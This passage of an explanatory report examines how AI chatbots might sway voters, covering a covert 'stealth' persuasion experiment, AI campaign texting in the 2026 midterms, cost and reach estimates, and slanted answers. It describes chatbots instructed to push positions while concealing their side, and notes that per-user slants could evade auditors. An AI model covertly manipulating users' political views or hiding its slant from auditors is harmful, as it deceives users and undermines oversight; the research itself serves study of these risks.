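Forgetting probably explains some of that weakness. Among people who had a conversation suited to the subject within 24 hours of the final survey, the complier effect was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure. These people selected themselves by what they talked about, so the comparison is only suggestive. The arguments were also short: the sentences about basic income totalled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

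Hearing the argument more often did not seem to make people more likely to change their views. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many chances the chatbot would get to make its argument. The third of users with the most predicted chances had 1.9 persuasive conversations on average, and the third with the fewest had 0.8, but both groups changed their views by about the same amount.

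The models themselves could persuade people. In a preliminary test with 1,000 participants, open conversations about basic income moved people 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5, the two models that ran the chatbot. Their instructions limited them when they ran the stealth chatbot, which, by one automated count, raised basic income in only 11% of the roughly 18 conversations per participant where it could have come up. A company less worried about being caught could have had the chatbot raise the topic much more often.

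### What it cost in goodwill

People in the stealth group still rated the chatbot 0.13 SD higher than the control group did for trying to persuade them and 0.12 SD higher for bias. They were also 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The open conversation was much more noticeable, with ratings 1.55 SD higher for trying to persuade them and 1.28 SD higher for bias.

This loss of goodwill is evidence of the dilemma that Velez and colleagues describe for companies, but it was small and only just statistically significant. Trust in the chatbot and the number of messages people sent did not fall. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, so the experiment could not show how many would have stopped using the chatbot if they had not been paid. A company with few good rivals might accept a loss of this size.

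The experiment could also overstate or understate the risk in other ways. Basic income was an easy topic to persuade people on, since politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas, and the payments and home-page suggestions created openings for persuasion that ordinary use would not. But the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, while a company could also train a model to be more persuasive or have it draw on slanted sources. Participants knew the study might expose them to persuasion, which could have put them on their guard, and they had used the chatbot for only four weeks before it began to argue.

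### How often people bring up politics

A chatbot has the best opportunity to influence people's politics when they raise the subject themselves. Polls from 2026 differ widely on how many people do. In October, 8% of the 5,273 American adults Pew surveyed said they were using chatbots to find information about that year's elections (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). In an AP-NORC poll published the same month, 21% said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The second figure includes people who only planned to use AI, and people do not always carry out their plans.

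The figure is higher still when the question is broader. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March poll of 1,000 adults, 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so the other 44% might do so at least occasionally. About 24% used them to check something they had seen online or heard from someone. A person who asks a chatbot whether a politician's claim about crime is true may not think of this as using AI to decide how to vote, but the answer could affect her choice. But 63% said they would be uncomfortable letting a chatbot help them choose a candidate.

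Records of conversations with AI show that people rarely discuss politics. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last week of September 2026. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. Politics, public policy and social issues together made up 5.75%. On the researchers' own platform, about 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterms. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026) also found that users seek information from Claude instead of recommendations, and seek more of it near elections.

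These low percentages do not contradict the polls, because they are shares of conversations and the poll results are shares of people. Suppose 100 people have 40 conversations each in a month. If 0.5% of those 4,000 conversations concern the election, that is 20 conversations, and up to 20% of the people could have had one. A single conversation could matter a good deal if it happens the night before someone votes.

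Undecided voters, whom campaigns most want to reach, may be the least likely to ask a chatbot about the election. In Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), 9% of people undecided about the congressional elections said they were likely to use a chatbot, compared with 15% of those voting Democratic and 17% of those voting Republican. Caucus AI works on how candidates appear in chatbots' answers, so it has no obvious reason to understate undecided voters' use of them.

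### AI canvassers in the 2026 midterms

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how a growing number of campaigns in the 2026 midterms contacted voters by text message and used AI to hold the conversations. One was the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat in West Virginia who called himself "personally pretty against AI" but used it because he wanted voters to feel that someone was listening.

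A person usually writes and sends the first text to a voter, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. It works from campaign-approved material, such as the candidate's website and past remarks, and records what voters care about. The co-founder of the texting company Convos told Deseret News (2026) that voters can text the same number again at any time during the campaign. His company worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026.

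Few people reply to political texts that use AI. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) quotes a partner at another company, Vector Political, who said that 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. But he also said that 2.5 million texts had led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. Both statements could be right if the company texts each person several times, or if many replies are only requests to stop.

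The rate was similar in Wisconsin, where a group supporting the liberal judge Chris Taylor used Convos before the state's Supreme Court election in April 2026. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that the group texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided, and that just over 10,000 replied. Taylor won easily, but the number of replies doesn't show whether the texts helped. Even if the conversations had raised her support by 10 percentage points among those who replied, far more than canvassers usually manage, she would have gained only about 1,000 votes.

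*Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents* (Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on a related method, which adapted the doorstep conversations about transgender people for a chatbot on social media. The software identified what a person was talking about and replied with prepared information and stories, so it was simpler than the AI that campaigns now use. After statistical adjustment, the estimates suggested that the chatbot reduced prejudice. However, the groups dropped out at different rates, and once the researchers allowed for how the missing people might have answered, the range of possible effects included zero.

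Voters tend to dislike the idea of AI canvassing. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) described a campaign contact to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. They randomly varied whether the campaigner was a person or a chatbot, and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade. In both countries, people found contact from a chatbot less acceptable, less beneficial and more threatening to their freedom to form their own views. They also trusted the organisation behind it less and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. An openly persuasive aim had the same five effects.

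The participants judged a description of a conversation about an issue they considered important, and people may object to something in principle but still use it. The chatbot did not consistently lower the sixth measure, willingness to take part. Still, a campaign that texts a million people and talks with 10,000 of them has to consider what the other 990,000 think of it.

Disclosure will make it harder for campaigns to avoid people's disapproval. Javaid reports that campaigns in North Dakota and California must tell people in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant. The head of one traditional texting company thought that a disclaimer would make the technology more ethical but defeat its purpose.

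### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of getting people to talk to a chatbot. In their survey experiments, a chatbot and a campaign video were about equally persuasive, and each still had an effect of about 5 percentage points a month later. The researchers then tried three ways of recruiting people to talk to a chatbot. To estimate the cost per persuaded voter, they divided the cost of a conversation by 0.05, the number of voters they assumed it would persuade.

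| How they found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Adverts on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with $1 for taking part | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a website for paid research participants | $2.39 | $48 |

Running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation. Almost all the remaining cost was for getting someone to talk, so cheaper AI would hardly reduce the cost per vote won. A more persuasive model would reduce it, because more of the conversations would win a vote.

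None of these methods could easily reach a whole electorate. Prolific had about 110,000 active American users, enough to yield 5,500 votes. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advert offering payment, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot, which is almost exactly the reply rate in Wisconsin. At that rate, showing the advert to 130 million Americans would produce 1.1 million conversations and about 57,000 votes.

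Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading a voter costs $100 with online video adverts and less with a chatbot. This comparison depends on their assumption that adverts would have only 1% of their survey effect in real life, while chatbots would keep all of theirs. The 1% figure was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted. The median estimate was 14%, which would reduce the cost of adverts to about $7 per voter. If chatbots also kept only 14% of their effect, their cost would rise to between about $340 and $530.

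Field studies put the cost of a vote at roughly $70 for Facebook adverts and well over $100 for television, which suggests that $100 is a more accurate figure for adverts than $7. The chatbot's figures have had no comparable check. The researchers noticed that people recruited through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than those recruited through Prolific, so it is probably too generous to assume that the chatbot keeps its full effect. It is therefore unknown whether chatbots are cheaper than adverts.

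### Reach, effect and forgetting

A rough calculation shows how much these obstacles matter together. The change in a candidate's share of the vote is

change = R × E × K

where R is the share of voters who have a persuasive conversation, E is the effect on those who have one, and K is the share of the effect that remains on election day.

Suppose 5% of voters talk to a chatbot that favours one candidate, and the conversation adds 4 percentage points to that candidate's vote among them. That is about what each chatbot added in the Canadian and Polish experiments if the two opposing chatbots contributed equally. Suppose also that 14% of the effect lasts until election day, roughly the share that remained after 5 to 10 months in the policy experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The chatbot would then add about 0.03 percentage points to the candidate's overall vote (0.05 × 4 × 0.14 = 0.028).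 Among a million voters, 50,000 would talk to the chatbot, 2,000 would change their voting intention, and 280 of those changes would last until election day.

Because the three factors are multiplied, doubling any of them doubles the result. What differs is how much room each has to grow.

| Scenario | R | E | K | Change in vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 4 pp | 14% | 0.03 pp |
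| Only 1% of voters reply | 1% | 4 pp | 14% | 0.006 pp |
| The chatbot is twice as persuasive | 5% | 8 pp | 14% | 0.06 pp |
| Conversations just before the vote | 5% | 4 pp | 100% | 0.2 pp |
| Half of all voters take part | 50% | 4 pp | 14% | 0.28 pp |
| Half of all voters, just before the vote | 50% | 4 pp | 100% | 2 pp |

Wider reach could increase the effect the most. Reaching all voters instead of 5% would multiply it by 20, while perfect timing would multiply it by about seven. Reach is also where campaigns currently do worst, with reply rates near 1%. But a campaign can choose when to send its texts much more easily than it can get people to answer them.

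Repetition could in principle make up for low reach. If each voter in the 5% had ten conversations and each was as effective as the first, the change would be 0.28 points, the same as reaching half of the electorate once. But if each conversation added half as much as the one before, ten would add up to only about twice the effect of one:

1 + ½ + ¼ + … + 1/512 ≈ 2

The change would then be less than 0.06 points. The stealth experiment gives some reason to expect diminishing returns, since people who had a greater number of persuasive conversations did not change their views any more than others did. However, the persuasion in that experiment came in passing remarks, and ten full conversations on different aspects of an issue might well have a larger combined effect.

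The calculation also assumes that the people who take part are typical voters. If people who discuss politics with a chatbot are mostly committed partisans, E will be smaller for them than for paid participants.

### Assistants and companions that people trust

The makers of popular assistants already have most of the reach that campaigns lack. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, together had 121 million daily users in March 2025. Users also come back, so a company would not have to rely on the effect of one conversation. Barnes had a similar worry about assistants and companions that people would trust over their friends.

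In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 13% used chatbots to get news, 10% used them for emotional support, and fewer used them for companionship. Suppose every chatbot used for emotional support favoured the same candidate, moved its users by 4 points, and kept them there by returning to the subject. Vote share would change by 0.10 × 4 = 0.4 points, about 14 times the starting point above. But this would require several competing companies to push in the same direction.

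Nobody has yet shown that months of trust make a chatbot much more persuasive. In the stealth experiment, people who had trusted the chatbot beforehand moved 0.060 SD and the rest moved 0.021 SD, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A month with a research project's chatbot is also a poor substitute for a year with an assistant that has helped someone through a divorce or a tax investigation. Experiments on that kind of relationship would be slow and ethically difficult, so we can conclude little from the lack of evidence.

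### Slanted answers to people's own questions

If users ask political questions themselves, a company only has to slant the answers to influence them. Velez and colleagues tested this before their main experiment. They paid participants to discuss social media with one of two versions of the chatbot, assigned at random. One version gave a balanced account of how social media affects mental health. The other argued that the effects were good, steered web searches towards favourable evidence, and never revealed that it was taking a side.

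The slanted version moved people 0.17 SD towards its position, five times the effect of eight weeks of hidden arguments about basic income. The effect fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and 0.03 SD after nine, when it was no longer distinguishable from zero. One belief shifted for longer than the rest, and eight weeks later people who had used the slanted version were still about 0.1 SD less likely to think that scientists agree social media is harmful. The researchers had not registered this test in advance. The study shows that a covert slant can work when users discuss such a subject, but not how often they would raise it themselves, because the researchers told them what to discuss.

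People also seem to ask chatbots about the kinds of races in which voters are easiest to persuade. Someone who asks about a judge or a state treasurer may know nothing about the candidates beyond what the chatbot says, and field experiments and television studies both found the largest effects in races like these. Higher Ground Labs (2026), which invests in technology for progressive campaigns, describes a Californian who faced 61 candidates for governor and uploaded his ballot to Claude. The writer did the same and compared it to talking with "one of my most politically savvy friends". NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reported that some midterm voters were using AI to research their ballots and to decide whom to vote for.

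People outside the company that runs a chatbot can also slant its answers. Campaigns have begun to study which websites chatbots rely on, so they can supply those sites with favourable material. According to Higher Ground Labs, chatbots answering questions about California's 2026 primary drew heavily on local non-profit newspapers, Facebook posts and the candidate statements on an official state website. Only one of the four candidates for governor that its contributors tracked had submitted a statement there, so the other three missed an easy chance to influence the answers.

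Anthropic (2026) tested its own model, Claude, with more than 600 versions of election questions to check whether it searched the web for current information. Searching guards against out-of-date answers, but a current source can still be slanted.

Velez and colleagues think outsiders could catch a company slanting its chatbot by asking it the same questions repeatedly and watching for changes in its answers. This should work if every user gets the same slant, but it would be harder if the slant depended on who was asking. In their experiment, for example, the chatbot argued for basic income with opponents and against it with supporters. Auditors would need accounts with realistic histories to see what different users see.

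### When a few votes are enough

Stealth persuasion had too small an effect to transform public opinion, but a campaign may need a much smaller change to win. About 23,000 people voted in the Pennsylvania legislative race that was decided by 28 votes. If 5% of them (1,150 people) had talked to a chatbot months earlier, 46 would have changed sides, and six or seven of those would not have changed back by election day. That would have moved the margin by about 13 votes, too few to alter the result. If the same conversations had taken place the day before the election, all 46 switches could have counted, moving the margin by 92 votes.

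A campaign cannot know in advance which race will be decided by 28 votes. It can focus on the districts that look closest, but its opponent can text the same voters. A company that controls a popular assistant would have an advantage over both campaigns, because it could slant answers in every close district at once and neither campaign could reply inside the conversation. The company would also take a large commercial and legal risk for a gain it could not predict.
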